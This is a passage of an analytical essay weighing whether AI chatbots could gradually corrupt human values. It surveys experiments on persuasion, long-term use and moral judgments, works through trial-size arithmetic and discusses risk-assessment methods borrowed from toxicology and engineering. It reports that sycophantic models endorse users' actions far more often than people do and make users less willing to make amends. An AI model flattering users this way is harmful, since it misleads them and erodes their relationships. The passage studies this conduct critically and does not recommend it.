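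*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) is closer to the invented case, since it deals with what people owe each other. A sycophantic AI raised participants' ratings of how right they were by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair things by 0.53 points. Participants also rated its answers as better and trusted it more, and their willingness to use it again rose by 0.51 points. A developer who relied on user approval might therefore choose the version that makes people less willing to apologise. The study measured judgments and intentions rather than lasting values, and people often fail to do what they intend.

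### A month of daily use

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

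The assigned conditions made little difference. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, emotional dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Even this comparison is open to question, because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4.

The heaviest users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than lighter users, even after adjusting for how they had started. But Fang and colleagues didn't control how much people used ChatGPT, so some may have used it more because they were having a lonely month. Every group used a chatbot, so the study also couldn't show whether ChatGPT caused the small average declines in loneliness and socialising. The researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

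In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same 28-day trial to study whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Daily conversations moved their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is the closest of the month-long results to a change in values.

The same researchers ran two shorter experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. They asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a person. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI, but talking to the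 AI made people more likely to choose it next time regardless of their original preference.

Whether someone chose the AI predicted how much they would like it, but was a poor predictor of whether it would change them. The change may reflect learning rather than corruption, since participants rated the AI's emotional support about a point higher than they had expected. The human alternative was also a stranger, so a preference for the chatbot doesn't show that participants would prefer it to a friend.

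A newer trial is better suited to studying slow effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and they also varied whether it remembered earlier conversations. Testing several strengths over repeated conversations lets researchers check whether an effect builds up. This trial concerned the psychological effects of companionship, but researchers could use the same design to study values.

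### Experiments on moral judgments and values

Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which persuaded people to judge various acts more leniently, also argued for stricter views when someone's first immorality rating was low. Among the 26 people in this comparison, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on the nine-point scale and was 4.7 two weeks later. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely participants would punish the wrongdoer was modest at first and had disappeared after two weeks, although by then those it had made stricter favoured harsher punishment.

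If the participants had come to care more or less about fairness, one might expect their ratings of immorality and punishment to move together. The researchers reply that punishment is a different kind of response, and that they told the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings. Still, some participants may have learned a new answer to one question without changing their values more broadly.

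*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values directly and did not instruct the chatbot to change them. The study asked 200 American adults to write advice about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner would rather stay. After each dilemma, participants completed part of the PVQ-RR, a standard questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble short descriptions of other people. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told not to recommend a decision or advocate any values. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

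The conversations moved people towards personal goals, such as success, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. Compared with the readers, they moved by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was close to zero. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far they had moved. The conversations also took about 3.7 minutes longer than the reading, so the study can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the extra time.

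The invented assistant moves its users in roughly the same direction, and the shift Rahman and colleagues measured was around 20 times as large as one month of that drift. Reassuringly, the measured shift faded within one session. But Rahman and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points (0.44 standard deviations) between two of their groups. They would almost certainly have missed a lasting change of 0.02 standard deviations per conversation.

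### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose researchers gave the invented assistant to one group for a month, kept it from another, and then measured how much each group cared about promises. The true difference would be 0.02 standard deviations. With n people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(2/n) standard deviations between the group averages (the standard error).

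By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that mark, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, which makes 2.8 in total. So 0.02 must equal 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 39,200 people in each group

The table assumes that each month's drift adds to the last, so a longer trial has a larger difference to detect. The required number of participants falls with the square of that difference, so a longer trial can be much smaller.

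| Length of trial | Total drift in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 39,200 |
| 6 months | 0.12 | 1,090 |
| 1 year | 0.24 | 270 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | About a dozen |

On these figures, a year-long trial of the assistant would need fewer people than Fang and colleagues recruited for their month-long trial. The four-week trials were too short to detect such a drift. Even if a trial of 2,028 people had only two equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.12 standard deviations, and the drift would take six months to get that large.

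Researchers can also recruit fewer people by measuring everyone's values at the start and adjusting for the differences. In a preliminary study by Rahman and colleagues, the same people's scores on different parts of a questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.79. If scores taken a month apart were as strongly correlated, a one-month trial would need about 14,700 people in each group instead of 39,200.

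The table is too optimistic if the effects fade. The persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured shrank by 85% in about ten months, or roughly 17% a month if it faded at a steady rate. If the assistant pushed its users by 0.02 standard deviations every month and each push faded at this rate, the drift would level off at about 0.11 standard deviations instead of reaching 1.2 after five years. The average user would end up near the 45th percentile of the original population instead of the 12th. A year-long trial would need about 1,500 people in each group instead of 270.

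This is a serious reason to doubt the larger figures in the invented case. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured how views on policy faded after people stopped talking to the AI. A person who keeps acting on a new attitude may form habits that strengthen it, and nobody knows whether a change in someone's commitment to keeping promises would fade or grow stronger.

### Keeping the groups apart

The calculation assumes that the assistant affects only the people who use it. But if a user keeps cancelling on a friend in the control group, the friend may start to take promises less seriously too. If people in the control group pick up a quarter of the effect this way, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.015 standard deviations, and a one-month trial needs about 70,000 people in each group. The researchers would also underestimate the total effect, because they would be comparing users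 with people who had also changed. They could instead overestimate it if people who have been let down come to value promises more.

People who don't use AI are also increasingly hard to find. Nearly half the participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were already using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. Researchers could pay regular users to stop, but that would show whether values recover after exposure, not whether exposure changed them. Some people in the control group may also start using a similar assistant. If a third of them did during a year-long trial, each group would need about 610 people instead of 270.

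Long trials also lose participants. In the persuasion experiments, about 31% of the people who had discussed policy skipped the follow-up. The rate was similar whether they had talked to an AI or a human, so dropout probably didn't distort that comparison much. It could distort a trial of the invented assistant much more, because returning for the final questionnaire means keeping a promise. The people whose commitment had weakened most might be the least likely to return, and in that case the researchers would underestimate the change.

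### Models and questionnaires that change

A developer may replace its model several times during a long trial, so the final result can mix the effects of different versions. Researchers could keep the old version running for their participants, but the result would then describe a model that most people no longer use. This matters less if different models have similar effects, and there is some evidence that they do. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted people's values by similar amounts. Shi and colleagues ran one of their short experiments with GPT-4o and repeated it with Claude Opus 4.6 to check the results.

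Questionnaires present a harder problem, because the people answering may come to understand the same words differently. A user who now counts fewer things as promises can still honestly agree with "I keep my promises" while letting down more people. She might also judge herself against friends who have changed as much as she has. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because the meaning changes more in the group that uses the assistant.

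The scoring method can also affect the result. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers using the PVQ-RR subtract each person's average rating from their score for each group of values. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants' original ratings for concern for others barely changed after they talked to a chatbot, but the adjustment made them seem to care less about other people, mainly because they had rated the other items higher. One could say that they cared about others as much as before, or that they cared less relative to everything else. The relative change is the one that matters when someone has to choose between a friend and a promotion.

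A general questionnaire can also hide a specific change. Being reliable towards friends and family is one of 19 values in the theory behind the PVQ-RR. Rahman and colleagues used short versions with only one item for this value, and they averaged it with four others about concern for people and nature. If the score on that item fell by half a point and nothing else changed, the average would fall by only a tenth of a point.

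Researchers could instead ask detailed questions about promises every month, but asking people about their values can change those values. Someone who has to think about her promises that often may start keeping more of them, and the trial would then show less drift than occurs among users who aren't asked.

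## The case for and against calling value corruption catastrophic

A trial could show how far people's values had moved, but not whether the change could ever amount to a catastrophe. Someone who thinks it could might argue like this:

1. AI use could shift the values of most people.
2. The shift could be for the worse, by standards those people had reason to accept.
3. People whose values have worsened become less able to recognise the change and reverse it.
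4. Their values will direct institutions and shape later AI systems.
5. So the loss could be vast and lasting.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assessor gives the first claim a probability of 60%. Assuming at each step that the earlier claims are true, she gives the second 50%, the third 20% and the fourth 50%. The chance that all four are true is then 3%, which would be high for a permanent loss. Changing the third probability to 80% would raise the total to 12%, and changing it to 2% would lower the total to 0.3%. People probably disagree most about the third claim, because societies have often changed for the worse and later recovered.

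### Could AI shift most people's values?

Teng and colleagues cite estimates that 900 million people use ChatGPT every week and more than 150 million use Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Even if nobody used both, that would be only about an eighth of humanity, but the share could easily grow. Whether the users' values would change for long is less clear. Teng and colleagues changed participants' moral ratings, and the change had not faded after two weeks, whereas earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions typically wears off within about three days. But their participants were young people recruited at one university.

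A critic could reply that values are resilient. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in repeated conversations. By a strict measure, the values of 1.9% to 6.4% of these characters drifted, depending on the model. The researchers note that long-term studies of real people also find stable values, but don't claim that their simulation reproduces how human values develop. Drift may have been rare simply because the models are good at staying in character.

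A population's values can also change while each person's values stay the same. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Some people changed their minds, but younger people also replaced older ones. An AI system that influenced only teenagers could change most people's values within a few decades without affecting anyone who was already an adult.

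People also care about many different things, and competing AI systems might pull them in different directions. Suppose five assistants split users equally, and each pushes the same value up or down independently of the others. The average push would typically be about 45% as large as a single assistant's (1/√5), so competition would weaken the drift but not remove it.

However, the assistants may not be independent. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that 11 leading models, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Voters had found the poster at fault in every one, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of them.

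Users rate flattering answers more highly, so competition could make all the assistants more flattering. But in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that users mocked it, and the company withdrew it within days. Users had noticed the flattery, though, and OpenAI might have kept a milder version.

### Would the change be for the worse?

Most people accept that they should apologise when they are in the wrong, and that they need to consider the other person's side to know whether they are. In the same research on flattery, the flattering AI was less likely than the other version to mention the other person or their point of view. A user who learned to judge her quarrels without considering the other person would be getting worse by a standard she already held.

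The same technology could make people better. A chatbot could just as easily ask how the friend who cooked dinner must have felt, and some changes that look like corruption would turn out to be moral progress. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's conclusion that we don't understand the moral future of people who live with new technologies well enough. So the evidence supports the claim that the shift could be for the worse, but hardly that it probably will be.

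### Losing the ability to correct the error

To correct their own values, people have to notice that they fall short of some standard, mind falling short, and then change. Value corruption can stop them from minding. Someone who forgets how to do arithmetic still has a reason to get help, because she wants the right change from a shopkeeper, but someone who has stopped caring about promises has no such reason to want to care again.

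But people use some of their values to check others. Users of the hypothetical assistant may still care about honesty and their friends, and a user who values honesty might be ashamed of her excuses. She becomes unable to correct herself only if the drift also affects the values she would use to do so, such as wanting to know the truth, listening to critics and admitting mistakes. These could be called corrective values.

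The flattery experiments give some reason to worry about corrective values, because flattered users became less willing to make amends. The effect was much the same across personalities and attitudes to AI, but the researchers didn't test whether it lasted.

People can also recover. The rating instructions in *Who's in Charge?* describe what recovery might look like, such as a user who returns to a conversation and says the values she adopted "didn't sit right". But knowing about the influence may not be enough to resist it. Teng and colleagues mention an experiment in which a biased AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes even when researchers had warned them about the bias.

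A society can correct itself through courts, newspapers, elections and children who disagree with their parents, so it doesn't have to rely on each person to correct herself. American eugenics is an encouraging case in some ways. The Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927, and states sterilised more than 60,000 people in all, with the support of many scientists. Most states had abandoned the practice by the 1970s, which shows that institutions can recover even from an error their own experts share.

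But this took about half a century, and it began with people who objected. Some victims fought sterilisation in court, the Catholic Church opposed it throughout, and Nazi Germany showed where such ideas could lead. If nearly everyone in every country had used the same assistant since childhood, there might be fewer people left to object. There would still be old books, religious communities and people who refused to use it, so a complete loss of outside criticism seems unlikely.

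How far values drift over generations depends on how much of the shift children inherit. Suppose each generation's use of AI moves its values by one standard deviation, on top of any shift it inherits from its parents. If children inherit half of their parents' total shift, the total levels off at two standard deviations. If they inherit four fifths, it levels off at five, and if they inherit all of it, it keeps growing. Nobody knows the real fraction, and a generation that rebelled against its parents' assistants could reverse the drift.

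### From people to institutions and later AI systems

People's values influence institutions, because voters choose governments and citizens serve on juries. But institutions can resist a change in values. The American constitution of 1787 still limits what voters can do, and amending it takes far more than a temporary majority.

Values can also pass into later AI systems, since developers train models on people's writing and ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how this could go wrong. Each person repeatedly measures an unknown quantity, with random errors, and tells an AI system what she believes. The AI pools everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it already includes her own belief, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence,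 and the cycle repeats.

Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating a belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. With N − 1 people and one AI, the outcome depends on the product

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If it is 1 or less, everyone's own measurements eventually lead them to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes more and more confident in a false answer. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are just above 0.1.

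Qiu and colleagues warn that the condition doesn't automatically hold in very large groups. For 100 million users, weights just above 0.0001 would be enough, which makes the error look almost inevitable, but an AI that learns from more people presumably gives each of them less weight. If it gave each user a weight of one hundred-millionth, the product would equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

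The model also assumes that there is a true answer and that people keep measuring it. These assumptions are reasonable for the distance to the moon, but people who disagree about promises may have nothing comparable to measure. That could make a shared error in values harder to correct, or it could mean there was no error.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model expressed opinions on four topics, including population decline. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information came from them. On all four topics, their opinions ended up near one extreme. But the copies received no new outside evidence, whereas real people can read the news or argue with their neighbours.

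The same researchers then looked for signs of the loop in about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 people and ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in what users wrote. Over a year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. Among the heaviest 1% of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. Users' messages might also have narrowed only because people had learned what the chatbot was good for.

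A developer can weaken the loop by relying on a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which shifts influence from the public's ratings to the values of a few employees. Those employees probably use AI assistants too, so they would need to keep the drift from reaching the document.

### Earlier fears about new media

The fear that AI will corrupt human values may be another false alarm. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king complains that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. Moralists in the eighteenth century feared that novels would corrupt young readers, and later critics feared the same of television, but people still keep promises and love their children.

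This record should make predictions of catastrophe less confident, but it can't rule one out. If writing, printing, novels, radio and television had each had a 10% chance of permanently ruining human values, the chance of getting through all five safely would still have been 59%. People also judge the results by values that these media helped to form. The Egyptian king was probably right that writing would weaken memory, since few readers today can recite an epic, but hardly anyone minds the loss.

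Later research has confirmed that television changes values, sometimes for the better. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) studied Indian villages that got cable television at different times. After it arrived, women reported less acceptance of domestic violence and a weaker preference for sons. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei (2019) studied the spread of Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels in Italy and found that people who had watched them as children were less civic-minded as adults. Neither effect was a catastrophe, but the Italian one lasted for decades.

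Other fears about media remain hard to test. Qiu and colleagues note that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion on whether recommendation systems trap people in echo chambers. Unlike older media, AI can answer a particular person's doubts, which gives it more opportunities to influence her, but it can also answer her questions about its own influence.

### Value corruption as a risk factor

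Doctors ask about smoking because it makes several fatal diseases more likely. Value corruption might similarly make catastrophes more likely, even if it never becomes one itself, by weakening the human judgement that other safeguards rely on. Raters decide which answers a model should learn from, testers decide how hard to look for dangerous abilities, and executives decide whether to halt development. Regulators and voters can intervene if the company gets it wrong.

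Suppose three people check a model independently, and each has an 80% chance of noticing a dangerous fault. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If each becomes a little less conscientious and notices it only 70% of the time, that chance rises to 2.7%, more than three times as high. It would be higher still if they all relied on the same assistant and so tended to miss the same faults.

This claim requires much less than the argument for catastrophe. Changing the judgement of a few hundred people might be enough to matter, even if most people's values stayed the same. A temporary change could matter too, because someone who recovers her conscientiousness can't undo a decision she made without it.

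*Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how such a gradual change might work. Repeated use of AI could alter how people judge things, when they hand tasks to it and how often they check its answers. The change could then spread to colleagues who don't use AI. The paper treats this as a substantial loss of agency.

Some of these changes would be deskilling or ordinary complacency. A reviewer who has forgotten how to find a fault, for example, has lost a skill and needs training. "Value corruption" better describes a reviewer who finds the fault but no longer thinks it is worth an argument with her boss. The flattery experiments make this kind of change somewhat believable, but their participants were discussing personal quarrels. Professional reviewers, who have colleagues and procedures, might be less susceptible.

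A critic could object that almost anything affecting human judgement is a risk factor, including tiredness and bad schools. AI might also improve judgement, for instance by pointing out faults that a tired reviewer has missed. Both points are fair, but an AI developer isn't responsible for bad schools, whereas it does build the assistant that its own reviewers use all day. So it has good reason to care about this risk factor even if it never adds value corruption to its list of catastrophes.

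### Legible and illegible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai gives a different reason to pay attention to problems like value corruption. Company leaders and policymakers understand legible problems well enough that they are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, until those problems appear solved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they probably won't delay a release. Solving only legible problems may therefore bring forward the release of powerful AI and leave less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing existential catastrophe.

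For example, suppose a developer will release a powerful system as soon as it has stopped the system from helping with bioweapons. The developer isn't worried about value corruption, but outside researchers have a 10% chance of solving that problem each year. If the bioweapon problem takes four years to solve, the researchers have a 34% chance of succeeding before the release. If extra work solves the bioweapon problem in two years, their chance falls to 19%.

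Value corruption seems to fit Dai's description of an illegible problem. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists several forms of it among the problems he has tried to explain, such as the danger that power granted by AI will corrupt those who get it. He thinks making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

Several readers doubted that leaders would wait for legible problems to be solved. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release. Some such problems do seem to exist, since OpenAI paused training in 2026 over the risk of cyberattacks, but there may not be many.

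In the example, suppose that leaving either problem unsolved at release carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the developer would wait, solving the bioweapon problem two years early adds about 1.5 percentage points of risk, because value corruption is then more likely to be unsolved at release. If the developer would have released the system after two years anyway, the early solution removes 10 percentage points of risk. The early solution is therefore worth having if there is more than about a 13% chance that the developer wouldn't wait.

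Dai also mentions a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve some legible problems before less legible ones. This seems plausible for value corruption. Developers already understand that flattery is a problem, and what they learn about its effects on users might help them detect slower changes. Another reader worried that solutions to legible problems often make illegible ones worse. His example was training models on human ratings, which can teach them to flatter.

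One reader suggested that most of the philosophical problems could wait until people had built a very powerful AI, as long as it let them correct it. This is a good reply for many of those problems, but a weaker one for value corruption, because the people who would have to correct the AI might have had their own values changed.

The same reader warned that legibility might be a good guide to importance, since some problems are neglected because they don't matter much, and that Dai's argument could draw talented people into fruitless speculation. Showing that a problem is hard to see doesn't answer this objection, because imaginary problems are hard to see too. Dai suggests telling decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so relying only on the ones they can see is very risky. This is a sensible general caution, but it doesn't help them decide which problem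 to work on or when it would be safe to proceed.

### The dilution objection

Someone could accept that value corruption is possible and still object to calling it a catastrophic risk. Cheap flights, dating apps and universities all change what people care about. If every such change counted, the category would apply to almost any popular product and wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

Testing for changes in values would make this worse. Suppose a developer checked each new model for effects on the 19 values in the theory behind the PVQ-RR questionnaire, using the usual 5% significance level. If the tests were independent, even a harmless model would have a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Stricter statistics could fix that, but it would still be hard to know how to respond to a real effect. For example, it isn't clear whether the developer should withdraw a model that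 led users to care slightly more about independence and slightly less about tradition.

Calling value corruption catastrophic could also divert effort from nearer dangers. One reader of Dai's post wrote that it had made him care slightly less about preventing AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If many specialists reacted the same way, less work would go into threats they know how to reduce and more into a harm that nobody can yet measure.

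The most worrying objection is that a government with the power to stop AI systems from corrupting values could decide which values count as corrupt. In 1988 Britain banned local councils from promoting homosexuality, and supporters of the ban said they were protecting children. It lasted until 2003 in England and Wales. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that met his standard of ideological neutrality, and the order described diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology. Asked for an example of a legible problem, Dai said the most legible one was probably "wokeness" for xAI.

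These objections are strong against a broad category with mandatory safeguards but weaker against one that covers only damage to corrective values, such as willingness to hear criticism, check claims and admit mistakes. An atheist and a Catholic can both want to keep these values, and most cultural changes don't threaten them. The narrow category would still leave hard cases, because people disagree about which critics deserve a hearing. It would also exclude the invented assistant unless its users' growing indifference to promises made them less willing to admit fault.

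The fear of diverting effort is a good reason not to move researchers from bioweapons risk to value corruption. But few psychologists and sociologists would otherwise work on bioweapons risk, so the fear is a weaker reason to stop them from studying value corruption.

A narrow category reduces the political danger but doesn't remove it, because an official could claim that his opponents' ideas made people closed-minded. Leaving value corruption off the list wouldn't stop politicians from interfering with chatbots either, since Trump issued his order without any such category. Letting independent researchers publish their findings would be safer than letting a government order corrections. Their measurements might also help people notice if a government was using AI to change its citizens' values.

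## Assessment methods that could register these harms

To measure a drift in values, researchers could borrow methods from fields that already deal with slow or diffuse harm. Toxicologists set limits for chemicals that take decades to make anyone ill, drug regulators look for side effects that trials missed, and environmental planners add up the damage from many small projects. Their methods can detect harm that no attacker caused. The hypothetical assistant is a hard test for these methods and for newer ones designed for AI.

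### A safe daily dose

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) describes how the agency sets limits for chemicals with long-term effects other than cancer. Toxicologists usually give groups of animals different daily doses and find the highest one at which they see no significant adverse effect. They then divide that dose by several uncertainty factors, usually 10 each, to allow for what the study didn't cover. The result is the reference dose, which even a sensitive person could probably take every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk.

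In a hypothetical example, rats swallow a chemical daily for 90 days. At 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, they gain 2% less weight than untreated rats, which the assessors don't consider adverse. At 25 milligrams they develop fatty livers, so the no-effect level is 5. EPA divides by 10 because people differ in sensitivity, by 10 because rats aren't people, and by 10 because 90 days isn't a lifetime. The study was unusually large, so EPA also applies a modifying factor of 0.8:

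reference dose = 5 ÷ (10 × 10 × 10 × 0.8) = 5 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.006 milligrams per kilogram a day

An assessor could treat time spent with the assistant as the dose. Suppose a six-month trial finds no adverse effect in people who use it for an hour a day. Dividing that hour by 10 for differences between people and by 10 again for the short trial gives a limit of 36 seconds a day, which hardly any user would accept. The EPA admits that the original choice of factors seems to have been rather arbitrary. Later data on chemicals gave that choice some support, but nobody has comparable data on advice.

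The method also assumes that the body can cope with small doses, so doses below some level do no harm. EPA doesn't make this assumption for chemicals that cause cancer. The assistant may have a safe dose if its effects fade between conversations, but it may not if they add up.

A careless developer could also benefit from a small study. With 100 people per group, a year-long trial would miss the assistant's drift about 60% of the time, and the developer could then record ordinary use as a no-effect level. EPA's *GenX Tox Assessment technical factsheet March 2023 Update* (2023) mentions an alternative, the benchmark dose. Assessors decide in advance how large an effect matters, then use a model to estimate the dose that causes it. They normally start from the low end of the estimated range, so a small, imprecise study leads to a stricter limit.

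Someone has to decide which effects are adverse. The EPA accepts that professionals can reasonably disagree about this, but a toxicologist who is unsure about a slight change in a rat's liver can look at what happens at higher doses. Studying heavier use would not settle the question for an AI assistant that makes people care less about promises, because some observers would call even the larger change an improvement.

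### Side effects that nobody reports

Regulators who monitor drugs after approval rely heavily on reports from doctors and patients. The US Food and Drug Administration launched a unified system for such reports in March 2026 (Oncology Practice Management, *FDA Launches Unified Adverse Event Monitoring System to Enhance Transparency and Efficiency*, 2026). But reports are poor at detecting some of the most important side effects, as the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) showed.

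More than 80 million people took rofecoxib between 1999 and 2004. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* cites a trial in which the drug caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease. At that rate, it could have caused about 1.3 million worldwide. The paper also explains that reporting systems miss delayed reactions, are poor at detecting common events, and receive reports of fewer than a tenth of serious reactions.

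Common illnesses are easier to study in medical records. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose by 18.5% while rofecoxib was on the market and closely followed prescriptions for rofecoxib and a similar drug. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia did not, which makes it less likely that people were simply going to hospital more often.

A researcher could look for the assistant's effects in the same way. She might compare how often customers and restaurants cancelled bookings in regions where the assistant became popular at different times. If only the customers' cancellations rose with use, that would be some evidence of an effect. But this method would miss most broken promises because nobody records them, whereas hospitals record nearly every heart attack they treat.

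It is also harder to tell what people use an assistant for. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that regulators can't track unapproved uses of medical chatbots. A general assistant has no approved purpose, so a researcher would have to work out which of its millions of uses might affect promises.

Good data may not settle the matter quickly either. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts that in June 2000 regulators had a trial result showing heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib, compared with 0.1% on another painkiller, naproxen. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Rofecoxib's label carried a warning from 2002, but the manufacturer withdrew the drug only in 2004, after a trial against a placebo. The withdrawal took four years even though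 everyone agreed that the effect was bad. The assistant's developer could accept the measurements and still call the change an improvement, on the grounds that users had stopped being pushovers.

### Many small effects together

American environmental regulations from 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and foreseeable projects. The regulations covered harm from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". In this kind of assessment, an agency starts with what is at risk, such as a salmon population. It chooses an area and a period, lists the dams, farms and fishing boats that affect the salmon, and estimates whether the population can withstand their combined effects.

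The assistant puts people's ability to rely on each other's promises at risk. Suppose everyone in a country uses one of ten equally popular assistants, and all ten cause the same drift. One company's monthly update would lower the national average by only 0.002 standard deviations, but a cumulative assessment of all ten companies' updates over five years would show a drop of 1.2 standard deviations.

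The approach depends on permits and known thresholds, which AI regulators mostly lack. An agency can withhold a dam's permit until it has seen the assessment, but no company needs a permit to update an AI assistant. Biologists can count salmon and estimate how many a river needs, but nobody knows how much unreliability a society can withstand.

Assessors can also underestimate how much has already changed. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline", in which each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks of its youth as normal. Old catch records can correct this mistake for fish, but when values change, the standard assessors use to judge the loss may have changed too.

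Even for rivers, these assessments are controversial because they can make reviews long and open-ended. In 2025, the White House council responsible for the American regulations rescinded them, and the Supreme Court ruled that an agency approving an oil railway didn't have to study the drilling and refining at either end of the line.

### Starting from what people could lose

Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to find hazards in complex systems such as aircraft. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that the assessor begins with losses, which can involve anything stakeholders value, and works back to the ways control could fail.

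A loss can occur without any part breaking. In one of the handbook's examples, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the cars when they travelled on ferries in Washington State, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly warns that an AI can operate exactly as trained and still cause hazards that lead to losses.

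The method has four steps, which an assessor could apply to the assistant as follows:

1. She names the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is that people can't rely on each other's word. The hazard is that users' commitment to promises falls by more than a set amount without the developer noticing.
2. She draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. A controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation, as *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains. The developer controls the assistant through training, and its feedback consists of user ratings and figures on how often people return.
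3. She looks for control actions that could be unsafe. One is retraining the assistant to please users more while knowing nothing about its effect on their values.
4. She explains how this could happen. Users rate an answer soon after reading it, and the friend who has cooked dinner never rates anything.

The analysis identifies a missing source of feedback, which is also the problem in another of the handbook's examples. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, but not in the real aircraft. The simulator didn't reproduce the slight dip a pilot feels as an aircraft stops, so pilots braked too hard for too long. Stronger pedals would have been the wrong remedy, just as a better persuasion test would be the wrong remedy for the assistant.

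STPA's results still depend on who chooses the losses. Leveson and Thomas let management, regulators or customers choose them, and their sample losses include the loss of customer satisfaction, which the assistant is very good at avoiding. They also require a hazard to be a condition that designers always want to prevent. Two aircraft flying too close together are a hazard, but an aircraft in flight is not, because flying is its purpose. Influencing people is likewise part of an adviser's purpose, and there is no agreed point at which that influence becomes a hazard. STPA's four steps also don't estimate the likelihood or size of a loss, so a company couldn't use them to compare the drift with a cyberattack.

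### Pathways and expected harm

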